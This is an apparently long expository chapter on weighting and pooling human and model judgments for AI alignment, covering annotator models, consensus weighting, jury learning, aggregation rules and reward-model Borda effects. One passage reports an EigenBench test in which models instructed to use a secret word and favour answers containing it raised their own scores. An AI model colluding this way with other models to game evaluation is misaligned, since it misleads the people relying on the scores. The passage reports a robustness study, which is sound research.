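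Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. They trained models on labels from NUTMEG and from other methods, then compared the models' predictions with the answers of new annotators in each group. NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think that people's views of offensiveness in this dataset did not vary systematically with these groups. For example, some annotators objected to encouraging comments that contained swear words, and others excused unkind comments that seemed sarcastic.

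### Who chooses the groups?

NUTMEG protects only disagreement that follows the groups the organisers choose. Suppose they divide the health panel into users (the patients and the carer) and professionals (the clinicians and the manager). Each group then answers all 20 questions unanimously, and everyone has high competence. But if the organisers divide the panel by age and clinician 1 is in a group with two patients, she disagrees with her group on ten of the 20 replies and looks careless, even though her answers are the same. In a test on real data, Ivey and colleagues also left out any group that supplied 5 per cent or less of the annotations, so the smallest minorities had no estimate of their own.

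In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators by their answers, which avoids collecting personal data. They measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, correct for chance, and put people who tend to agree in the same cluster. Each cluster then gets its own label for every text. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this sorted 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models trained on cluster labels predicted the final labels better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator's labels separately.

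This result is weaker evidence for preserving dissent than it appears, because Belay and colleagues scored their models against majority-vote labels, and a model can do well on that test by predicting the majority's view more accurately. They also set the number of clusters by the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text, so a dataset with three annotators per text gets three clusters even if it contains two points of view or six. Careless annotators can also be mistaken for a community by an analyst who looks only at the answers, since four people who always click the first option will form a perfect cluster.

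Even accurate group labels don't settle how the health assistant should respond when users accept a reply and professionals reject it.

### Telling dissent from error

The seven members' judgments of the 20 replies have at least three explanations. The patients and carer may always be right while the other three members guess, or the other way round. Or the two groups may have different standards and each apply their own without error.

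Dawid and Skene's model can represent only the first two explanations. The first requires 60 answers to be guesses (three people, 20 answers each), and the second requires 80. Each extra guess halves the probability of getting exactly the recorded answers, so they are about a million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. This ratio comes entirely from the group of four having one more person than the group of three, though it may look like overwhelming evidence that the four are right. The third explanation requires no guesses, but analysts can't consider it if they have assumed that each question has one right answer.

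Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different states of the world would produce the same data, so the data can't show which one is real. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help. If each member judged 2,000 replies with the same pattern, the first explanation would beat the second by an even larger margin, but that margin would still reflect only the size of the blocs. The analysts have to assume, without support from the data, either that everyone shares one answer or that each of certain groups has its own. On a disputed value question, that assumption determines in advance whose disagreement counts as error.

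People who use these models can reasonably reply that the models still detect carelessness. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the rest of the panel only by chance, disagrees with people who share her background, and contradicts herself when a question is repeated, none of which a sincere dissenter does reliably. NUTMEG's high correlation with true competence shows that a model can detect random answering even when groups disagree, at least when the organisers know the groups. Giving random clicks the same weight as considered judgments would also be unfair to the people who took the task seriously and would add noise to the training data.

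This defence works for random answering but not for consistent error. Suppose a member reads the scale backwards and gives 0 to the replies she likes best. Her answers are perfectly stable, as are those of a member who really holds the opposite view, so the organisers would have to ask her or read her written reasons to tell which she is. Asking a real dissenter also gives them a reason they might otherwise never have heard.

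Developers can use the same statistics to look for difficult questions instead of bad members. They can then collect more judgments on those questions or put them to a discussion, without deciding who is competent. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to flag arguments whose underlying values people would disagree about. For example, one person may read a case for multi-party politics as an appeal to equal opportunity, while another reads it as an appeal to security. On a combined measure of precision and completeness, where 1 is the maximum, random guessing scored 0.51. Models that predicted disagreement directly scored up to 0.80, while models that predicted each annotator's answer and then looked for differences scored 0.36 at best. The study covered only four annotators, all with Western backgrounds.

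For the health panel, organisers could include a few replies that are unacceptable under every value system represented on the panel, such as a cake recipe in reply to a question about asthma. They could also repeat several questions a week later. A member who fails both checks was probably not paying attention, and the organisers could ask her to answer again or leave her answers out. Members who pass should keep the weights announced at the start, however few others agree with them.

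## Weights assigned by members or organisers

Weights announced at the start can be unequal. Members can decide how much each of them should count, or organisers can decide for them. Either kind of *assigned weight* needs no answer key or statistical model, because it records a decision about how much say each person should have. That decision still needs a justification and someone with the right to make it.

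### Dividing respect

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described the best-known way for members to weight one another. Each member divides one unit of respect among everyone on the panel, including herself, then replaces her judgment with the average of everyone's judgments, weighted by the respect she gave them. The members repeat the averaging, keeping their weights fixed, until their judgments converge. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner built a theory of rational agreement on the same mathematics in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981).

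Suppose three members of the health panel divide their respect like this:

| Respect given by | To patient 1 | To clinician 1 | To the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clinician 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Carer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They rated policy A (recommend a treatment) 10, 0 and 8. After one round, patient 1's rating is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.6.

| Round | Patient 1 | Clinician 1 | Carer |
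|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.60 | 3.60 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 5.54 | 4.64 | 5.22 |
| 3 | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| Limit | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

The limit is a weighted mean of the original ratings, with weights of 0.238 for patient 1, 0.429 for clinician 1 and 0.333 for the carer. Organisers can find these weights without going through the rounds. Each final weight equals the respect a member receives, with each giver's respect multiplied by the giver's own final weight. For patient 1, that means

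w₁ = 0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ + 0.1w₃

The other two members have similar equations, and the three weights add up to 1. The ratings don't appear in these equations, so a panel could settle its weights before anyone has seen the policies.

The members' judgments are certain to converge if two conditions hold. A chain of respect has to lead from every member to every other, directly or through other people, and at least one member has to give some respect to her own judgment. If two members started with ratings of 10 and 0 and each gave all their respect to the other, they would swap ratings forever. Two camps that respected only their own members would each settle on their own answer.

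Agreement is also possible when only one group respects the other, but the group that receives no respect from the other ends up with no weight. Suppose a panel consists of patients and clinicians, and the patients give the clinicians 1 per cent of their respect while the clinicians give the patients none. Repeated averaging slowly moves the patients entirely to the clinicians' view.

### Does respect require averaging?

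Lehrer and Wagner argued that members who respect one another are committed to the consensus that repeated averaging produces. If clinician 1 gives patient 1 a fifth of her respect but leaves her own rating at 0, she acts as if she had given patient 1 none, so refusing to average is inconsistent with the respect she claims to have. The same reasoning applies after each round of averaging until no disagreement is left.

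This is persuasive when respect means trust in someone's reliability. DeGroot designed his model for people estimating an unknown quantity, and someone who trusts a colleague's estimates has a reason to move her own towards them. On a question of value, respect can take other forms. Clinician 1 may listen carefully to patient 1, look for flaws in her own view and accept an equal vote, without thinking that patient 1's rating of 10 makes policy A any better. Similarly, a vegetarian can respect her meat-eating friends without finding meat slightly more acceptable after each conversation.

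Repeating the average also counts some opinions twice. In the second round, patient 1 takes account of the carer's new rating of 5.8, which already includes the clinician's 0 and patient 1's own 10. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel treat failing to allow for such repetition as a bias in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003). Defenders of the model can reply that the weights in later rounds measure something new, namely how well each member judges who deserves respect. But a clinician may be good at judging treatments and bad at judging people, so the same weights need not describe both abilities. Lehrer and Wagner also developed a version in which the weights change from round to round, but members would then have to supply new weights each time.

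Members can also increase their own weight in this model by keeping more of their respect for themselves. If patient 1 kept 0.9 of her respect instead of 0.5 and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, her final weight would rise from 24 to 61 per cent. If she kept all of it, she would have all the weight. Organisers can prevent this by making members divide their respect only among the others. In the example, the weights would then be 0.281, 0.404 and 0.315. Members could still agree privately to favour one another, even if the ballot were secret.

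### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to language models that judge one another. The researchers start with a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a "constitution", here a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. Two models answer a question, and a third decides which answer fits the constitution better or declares a tie. The researchers don't show the criteria to the answering models or tell the judge which model wrote which answer. Each judge gets every pair in both orders, and the researchers record a tie if it picks a different answer the second time.

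They fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and lets judges interpret the constitution differently. From this they estimate T<sub>ij</sub>, roughly the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. Model j's final score is

t<sub>j</sub> = t<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1j</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>T<sub>2j</sub> + … + t<sub>n</sub>T<sub>nj</sub>

so a judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. Chang and colleagues describe this as a rotating judgeship in which each judge appoints the model that answered best as its successor. A model's score is the share of the time it would serve as judge.

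The weighting is based on the assumption that models which fit a constitution better are also better at judging other models by it. Chang and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They think a kind model is probably a good judge of kindness, but a plainspoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speech.

To check the method against people, the researchers had seven humans, including some of themselves, compare answers for kindness. They then measured the distance between each pair of judges' preferences on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model. However, the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, it is about 0.37, so the models were slightly closer to the humans than the humans were to one another. This may be because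 each person's preferences were estimated from only about 400 judgments, which makes the estimates noisy. The check also compared individual judges, so it didn't test the weights.

A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. Turning the resulting ranking into the ranking by accuracy would take 12 swaps of neighbouring models, out of a possible 105. A random ranking would be that close about once in 200,000 tries. The top-ranked model was the fourth most accurate.

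That result is impressive but is weak evidence for unequal weights. The most trusted model had only 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted, so equal weights would probably have produced much the same ranking. The published kindness scores also imply fairly even weights, from 9 to 17 per cent among eight models.

The GPQA result is even weaker evidence for using the method on values. Good models tend to agree on a science question because they have found the same right answer, but models may agree about kindness because they learned from similar text, and there is no answer key to expose a shared mistake. Chang and colleagues showed how much the group's make-up can matter by adding models instructed to use a secret word and to favour any answer containing it. These models' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, though they didn't always follow their instructions and the other models'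 scores relative to one another barely changed. The method can find a shared standard when there is one, as GPQA shows, but otherwise a model's score measures its standing among the models that the organisers happened to include.

Chang and colleagues also describe a version that gives human judges a fixed share of the weight. Whoever runs the calculation has to choose that share.

### Shares for whole groups

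Organisers of a stakeholder panel more often assign weights to groups than to individuals. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped build models of how they would allocate donations. As *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains, each stakeholder's model ranks the options, and the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, combines the rankings. The participants set each group's share of the vote. They did not think that equal standing required equal shares, and they gave the largest share to the charity's staff.

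Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the system's user set the weights. They trained a model on ratings of how toxic online comments were, to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The user specifies how many of the 12 seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them, repeating the draw 100 times to reduce the influence of chance.

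Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and the researchers analysed 16 of these juries. The existing dataset amounted to a jury that was 74 per cent White. Compared with that jury, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These figures imply that White people held about a quarter of the seats, and that each non-White annotator had nearly nine times the weight of each White annotator.

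The new juries reversed 13.6 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The reversals were concentrated among comments that divided annotators. Gordon and colleagues also found that their system predicted the chosen jurors' ratings better than the standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05. Neither finding shows that the new decisions were better, and the researchers acknowledge that a user could choose racist jurors or exclude a relevant group.

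In the health panel, such a user can change which policy scores higher by reassigning one seat. Suppose the developer gives patients six of the 12 seats, clinicians three, carers two and managers one, and uses each group's average ratings. Policy A then scores 6.29 and policy B (lay out the options) scores 5.96. If the developer moves one seat from patients to managers, B scores higher, at 6.07 to A's 5.49.

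Both projects predate current language models, and later work has taken the choice of weights in two directions. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for dividing a shared budget. Participants first define their values, meaning the kinds of impact they care about, and give each a weight. The algorithm then gives each value a proportional share of a virtual budget, alongside the participants' individual votes. The process produces a receipt for each participant and each value showing how the algorithm spent that share, so people can inspect the effect of the weights they chose.

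*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests that when many people contribute parts to an AI system, those who contribute more could be given more weight in decisions. The researchers ran their systems centrally and did not test this. Weighting by contribution makes sense as a reward, but a hospital that supplied a large medical component would have more say than patients who had no data or software to offer. Giving every comparison equal weight similarly favours whoever supplied the most comparisons.

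### Weighting by stake

The moderators' reasons for favouring some groups suggest what people mean when they want weights to reflect stakes. Seven moderators mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned marginalisation or past harm, and four mentioned whether the comments targeted the group. Only the last reason directly concerns how much the present decision affects someone. Experience may be a reason to trust a person's forecasts, and past harm may be a reason to compensate a group or correct for its earlier exclusion. Organisers who call all of these "stake" will find it hard to explain the resulting weights.

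Even when stake is clearly defined, it is hard to measure. In the running example, A overtakes B once each patient's weight is more than one and a third times that of each other member. Patients probably have more at stake than the hospital manager, but the choice of policy depends on whether they have 20 or 40 per cent more, and nobody can measure stake that precisely. Asking members to report their own stakes would encourage them to exaggerate.

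Organisers who multiply ratings by stake may also count a member's stake twice. The case for weighting votes by stake assumes that a vote shows only which option a person favours, but a rating from 0 to 10 can also show how much she cares. If patient 1 gave A a 10 and policy C (refer to a clinician) a 0 because her health depends on the answer, the gap between the two ratings already reflects her stake. Organisers can reduce the overlap by asking members what the assistant owes users in general and dealing with their personal stakes separately.

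A recent formula tries to estimate stakes before anyone scores the options. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, trained a language model to plan trips for groups whose members want different things. Ideally, they would weight each traveller by how much the traveller gives up by joining the group instead of going alone. That is expensive to calculate, so they use the difficulty of the traveller's requirements instead. If d<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty score for traveller i, the weight is

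w<sub>i</sub> = e^(d<sub>i</sub>/τ) / (e^(d<sub>1</sub>/τ) + … + e^(d<sub>n</sub>/τ))

The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are, and a large value makes them nearly equal.

In the paper's example, each firm requirement adds 1 point of difficulty and each softer preference adds half a point. Traveller A has four firm requirements, C has two and B has none, and each has two preferences, so A's difficulty score is 5, C's is 3 and B's is 1. With τ set to 2, A gets 67 per cent of the weight, C 24 per cent and B 9 per cent. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40 for A, 0.80 for C and 0.95 for B scores 0.72 overall with equal weights but only 0.55 with the new weights, because A, the hardest traveller to please, has the most weight and is the least satisfied.

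This weighting protects someone who uses a wheelchair or has a severe allergy, whose trip a bad plan could ruin. But it also rewards people for making demands. If B added four firm requirements, B's weight would rise from 9 to 42 per cent. A value panel would be even easier to manipulate, since a member could describe every preference as a matter of principle. The formula is more useful when organisers can verify the requirements.

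### Weighting by population share

Weighting by population share is easier to calculate, provided the organisers have chosen the population. Each group gets a total weight equal to its share of the population, and this weight is divided equally among its members on the panel. Suppose the developer expects users of the health assistant to be 70 per cent patients, 25 per cent carers, 4 per cent clinicians and 1 per cent managers. The weighted ratings are then 8.8 for A, 6.0 for B and 1.2 for C. If the population were everyone who works in hospitals, clinicians and managers would have most of the weight and C would probably win.

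The calculation also reduces the effective size of an already small panel. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of respondents by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For these seven members, the result is 4.4, and the one carer has a quarter of the total weight.

Weighting people by their share of the population works well when a developer wants to know what users think, but less well for deciding how the assistant should treat a small group. If 1 per cent of users have a condition that makes a wrong recommendation fatal, population weighting would give them only 1 per cent of the say over a rule that could kill them. The moderators in the jury study chose not to follow population shares for a similar reason. A developer can report the population-weighted result as a measure of opinion and still give the vulnerable group more say in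 the decision, or a right to object to it.

### Who weights the people who set the weights?

Suppose the members of the health panel choose the weights themselves, and each proposes 40 per cent for their own group and 20 per cent for each of the other three groups. If the organisers average the proposals with each group counting equally, every group gets 25 per cent. If each person counts equally, the patients get 29 per cent, the clinicians 26 per cent, and the carer and the manager 23 per cent each. The panel therefore needs weights to combine the proposals, and it would need another set of weights to choose those.

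A vote held under a set of weights can't justify those weights, because a group with most of the say, whether patients or clinicians, could vote to keep it. Repeated averaging doesn't solve this problem. In Lehrer and Wagner's model, members judge one another at every level, but someone chose to start by giving each member exactly one unit of respect to divide.

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) studies whether adding a level of judges helps on questions with right answers. Experts vote between two answers, and separate judges decide how much each expert's vote should count. A judge estimates each expert's accuracy from how often the expert would agree with the judge. If the judge is right with probability ½ + a and an expert with probability ½ + b, they agree with probability ½ + 2ab. The judge then weights the expert's vote by the log-odds of agreement.

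Even a judge who is only slightly better than chance ranks the experts correctly, and gives positive weights to those better than chance and negative weights to those worse. In one example, five experts are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The group is right 82 per cent of the time with equal weights and 90 per cent with the best possible weights. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time chooses weights that make the group right 89.8 per cent of the time. However, a judge who is worse than chance reverses the ranking and favours the least reliable experts.

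Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, prove that several imperfect judges can together produce the best weights even if none could alone. This happens when the geometric mean of their estimates of each expert's odds of being right equals the true odds. They concede that this condition may be unrealistic in many situations.

Appointing judges also leaves the panel with fewer votes, because a person who judges the experts can't vote as one. In simulations with 5 or 11 people whose abilities were spread evenly over a range, setting one person aside as a judge nearly always made the group less accurate than a simple majority vote of everyone. One judge did help when highly competent people were rare, because the judge could give them more weight, but adding more judges seldom helped further. Abramowitz and colleagues observe that this casts doubt on the layers of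 senior reviewers at scientific conferences.

These results limit the regress for factual questions, since a mediocre judge can be good enough and further levels bring little benefit. They don't carry over to values, because "better than chance" has no meaning without a right answer. A judge who weights members by agreement then favours those who share the judge's opinions. A clinician would give extra weight to the other clinician, and a patient to the other patients.

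Abramowitz and Mattei suggest that if nothing is known about the judges, treating them equally may be most reasonable. Equal treatment is also a sensible place to stop on a value question, because an equal vote on the weights, held before the members know which policies they will rate, gives nobody an advantage that an earlier decision would have to justify. But this is a moral judgment about fair procedure, and members who think patients should control decisions about their own care may reject it. The developer can't remove that disagreement by adding another vote, but it can take responsibility for the choice and publish its reasons.

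### Weights that nobody chose

Even when developers don't set any weights, their system still applies some, and those weights may change without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues studied automated graders that give a single score to a plan affecting several people. They produced 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, and 55 variants of each with the same content presented differently. Three language models then scored them.

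For plans of medium or high quality, the variance between scores for the same plan was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, it was 2.6 times the variance from rescoring identical text. In one case, changing only the order in which the plan discussed three travellers raised one model's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Another model's scores for that plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

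Some of this came from shifting weights. One model, asked to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller, gave different weights for different versions of the same plan. With eight travellers, this moved the final score by an average of 14 per cent of its typical spread, and by at least 38 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Replacing the model's weights with equal ones reduced the variance from 0.96 to 0.72. However, changes in the weights accounted for only 2 to 7 per cent of the total variance in scores, so unstable estimates of people's satisfaction were probably a larger problem.

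Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to fix the weights in advance using the difficulty formula and to estimate each traveller's satisfaction separately. A planner trained this way scored 7.07 for overall group satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for one trained on a grader's single overall score, and it treated the travellers more evenly. But the comparison didn't include a planner trained with equal weights, so the improvement may have come entirely from the separate estimates. In the stability tests, equal weights did about as well as the difficulty weights. A developer who uses an automated grader can therefore fix the weights before scoring, as Zheng and colleagues do, without adopting their formula.

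Training can also change how a model prioritises groups. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version ranked five stakeholder groups 50 times for each of eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
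| Ranked shareholders first | 69% | 28% |
| Ranked customers first | 8% | 42% |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

Park turned the rankings into weights by giving 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on. The distance adds up how far each group's weight is from one fifth. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.4, so both versions had a nearly fixed order of priorities. Training mostly changed which groups came first and left the weights nearly as unequal as before.

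Park concludes that organisations which adopt a company's model also adopt its priorities. The experiment only partly supports this, because it tested one small model, and rankings in short invented scenarios may not predict how a model treats people in longer tasks. The untrained version was also worse at following the required format, so some of the difference may reflect the trained version's better understanding of the question. A developer who trains a health assistant on a panel's weighted judgments nevertheless starts from a model that may already favour clinicians over patients, or the reverse. Asking the model to rank the panel's groups before and after training would show whether the panel's weights had replaced its original ones.

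## Turning weighted judgments into one answer or several

After fixing the weights, the developer still has to choose a pooling rule, and that choice can change the result as much as changing the weights. The table shows five rules applied to the ratings in the running example, with every member given the same weight.

| Rule | A: recommend | B: lay out options | C: refer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
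| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 8 | 7 | 6 | A |
| Median rating | 8 | 6 | 2 | A |
| Mean rating | 5.43 | 6.00 | 4.14 | B |
| Worst rating | 0 | 5 | 0 | B |

A wins its majority contests (head-to-head votes) by four to three, but the size of anyone's preference doesn't affect the result. The carer rated A only one point above B. If she had rated B one point above A instead, B would have won both of its contests.

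Adding up ranks is called the Borda count, after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. This method also put A first earlier. A policy gets one point each time a member ranks it above another policy, so the rule favours policies that do well on average against all the others.

The median is the middle rating when all seven are in order. For A, this is the carer's 8. The clinicians and the manager gave A ratings of 0, 1 and 0, and the median would still be 8 if all three had given it a 7. Members therefore have less to gain from exaggerating, but the median doesn't show how strongly those three object.

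The mean reflects the size of each member's preference. A's four supporters prefer it to B by 13 points in total, and the other three members prefer B to A by 17, so B wins. The last rule picks the policy whose lowest rating is highest. This protects whoever likes the result least, but it lets any one member block a policy with a low rating, and the members' weights don't affect the result.

Giving the patients extra weight can put A ahead of B under the mean, but switching to the median puts A ahead without changing the weights. Members who know their weights but not the pooling rule therefore can't tell how much influence they have.

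The best rule depends on what the ratings mean and how much the organisers trust them. If 0 means "I could not accept this", the two zeros for A are a good reason to use the mean or the worst rating. If members use the scale differently from one another or are likely to exaggerate, the median or a majority vote is safer.

### From the median to the midpoint

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, describe a family of rules that differ only in one number, p. Each rule looks for the collective judgment closest to the members' judgments, and p determines how to measure closeness. For one policy with ratings x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the collective rating is the number c that minimises

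(w₁|x₁ − c|^p + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1 and the weights are equal, the formula adds up the distances. Moving c towards the side with more members shortens more distances than it lengthens, so the best c is the median. When p is 2, squaring makes large distances count for more, and the best c is the mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the best c moves to the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings.

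| p | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 8 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 2 (mean) | 5.43 | 6 | 4.14 | B |
| ∞ (midpoint) | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | B |

B stays at 6 because its ratings are symmetrical around 6. A falls as p rises and is lower than B once p exceeds about 1.5.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the rule utilitarian when p is 1 and egalitarian when p is infinite. These labels can mislead a developer who treats ratings as measures of welfare. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose B, which has the highest mean, but setting p to 1 selects A. The midpoint, which the rule gives when p is infinite, is egalitarian only in the sense that it minimises the largest distance between the collective rating and any member's rating. A policy has a midpoint of 5 whether everyone rates it 5 or half the panel rates it 10 and the other half rates it 0, so the midpoint doesn't protect members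 from a policy they reject. The weights also drop out of the formula when p is infinite, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the result.

The method can combine people's interpretations of values as well as their priorities. For example, people show respect at a funeral by wearing black in some cultures and white in others. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on residents' views of energy policy in a Dutch municipality and on survey data about the values of European countries, and found that the consensus changed with p.

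In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend setting p to 1 when participants are representative and have similar views, and to infinity when a decision matters most to a minority, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps. They suggest a value in between when poorer residents are less likely to vote, to give those residents more influence. But a higher p gives more influence to people with unusual views, who may not be poor. Weighting each group by its share of the population would correct for uneven turnout more directly.

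### Compromise by sum or by product

Choosing the policy with the highest mean rating is the same as choosing the one with the highest sum of ratings. A developer could instead multiply the ratings and choose the policy with the largest product, which economists call the Nash product. Low ratings reduce a product more than they reduce a sum, so this rule favours policies that give everyone some benefit.

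In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule better matches people's idea of a good compromise. They asked American adults to choose between proposals from a local health department. In one scenario, each proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit for three equal-sized groups.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
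| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, and proposal three has the largest product. The researchers ran four versions of the survey, which showed a chart illustrating the sum, a chart illustrating the product, both charts or neither. In each version, participants gave 216 responses to scenarios where the two rules selected different proposals. Between 116 and 165 of these responses favoured the proposal with the largest product, and only 24 to 38 favoured the one with the largest sum. Random choices would have given each about 72. The preference for the product was weaker without charts, but it held even when participants saw only the chart illustrating the sum. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that protects the worst-off group.

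This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. But the survey's wording, "best compromise", may have encouraged participants to choose balanced proposals. The survey also concerned benefits such as money and waiting time, and people may think differently about moral disagreements. Many participants seem to have found the numbers difficult. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 to 100 of the 132 responses in each version were for that proposal. The two rules also seldom disagree in practice. The researchers' counts imply that they disagree in at most 1.5 per cent of cases in three existing datasets.

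The product partly avoids the problem of comparing members' scales. Doubling all of one member's ratings doubles every policy's product, so the ranking stays the same. But the result depends on where the scale's zero is, because a single rating of 0 makes the whole product 0. In the running example, A and C both have a product of 0, so B wins. If the developer adds 1 to every rating to remove the zeros, B's product is still 36 times A's. The sum and the product both favour B, whereas a majority vote favours A. The survey didn't test whether people would prefer either the sum or the product to a majority vote.

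### The rule inside a reward model

Reward modelling has a pooling rule built in. The Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda counts if the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair of responses equally often and lets the model give each response any score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof.

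Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons in which people choose response y over response z, and let σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which rises with the gap between their scores. Once training has found the best-fitting scores, the predicted and actual win rates of each response match when added up over all the responses z:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z)

If we also count each response as tying with itself, the left side is an increasing function of the response's score, and this function is the same for every response. The right side is the response's Borda count, apart from a constant and a change of scale. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

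If the seven members of the health panel always choose the option they rated higher, A wins 57 per cent of its comparisons, B 50 per cent and C 43 per cent. The fitted scores are 0.19 for A, 0 for B and −0.19 for C, so the reward model ranks A first, although B has the highest mean rating.

The model can't recover the means because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that showing this information lowers welfare by 1 unit for each of 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for each of the rest. The average gain is 1.2 units. If the rest gained only 2 units each, the average would be a loss of 0.4 units. People who always choose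 what benefits them would make the same choices in both cases, so no method could distinguish the cases using only the comparisons.

More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that estimates of people's average scores can be wrong by any amount, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each annotator can supply the missing information in some models, as can asking for the best of three responses. Asking for ratings is simpler if organisers trust the scale. Even with accurate measures of how strongly people feel, organisers must still decide how much strong feelings should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

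Before training, many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A four-to-three split then counts the same as a unanimous vote. Suppose the clinicians and the manager had ranked B first, C second and A last. A would still win both of its majority contests, so the Copeland rule would choose A. But B would have the highest Borda count, with 10 points to A's 8 and C's 3.

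The clinicians and the manager could also get B chosen under the Borda count by pretending to hold that ranking. They like C best but prefer B to A, so they would gain by hiding their first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in RLHF have the same kind of incentive.

Reward models have to score responses they haven't seen, so they can't learn a separate score for each response. Halpern and colleagues discuss models that score responses by adding up weighted features. Such a model can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The same feature weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. A developer should therefore check the trained model on cases where every annotator agreed.

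### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of policy C that every member likes slightly less than the original. C gains seven points, because all seven members rank it above the new version, but A and B gain only four each. The counts become 12 for A, 11 for B, 13 for C and 6 for the new version. C moves from last place to first, although nobody changed their mind about the original three policies.

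Language models often produce near-duplicates, because they can express the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues tested how near-duplicates affect a standard reward model, using the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data and retrained it, descriptions about art scored highest.

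They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. A program converts each answer into a point in space, placing similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395, while the first two answers keep 0.34 and 0.24. The model then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores roughly the same after the researchers added near-duplicates.

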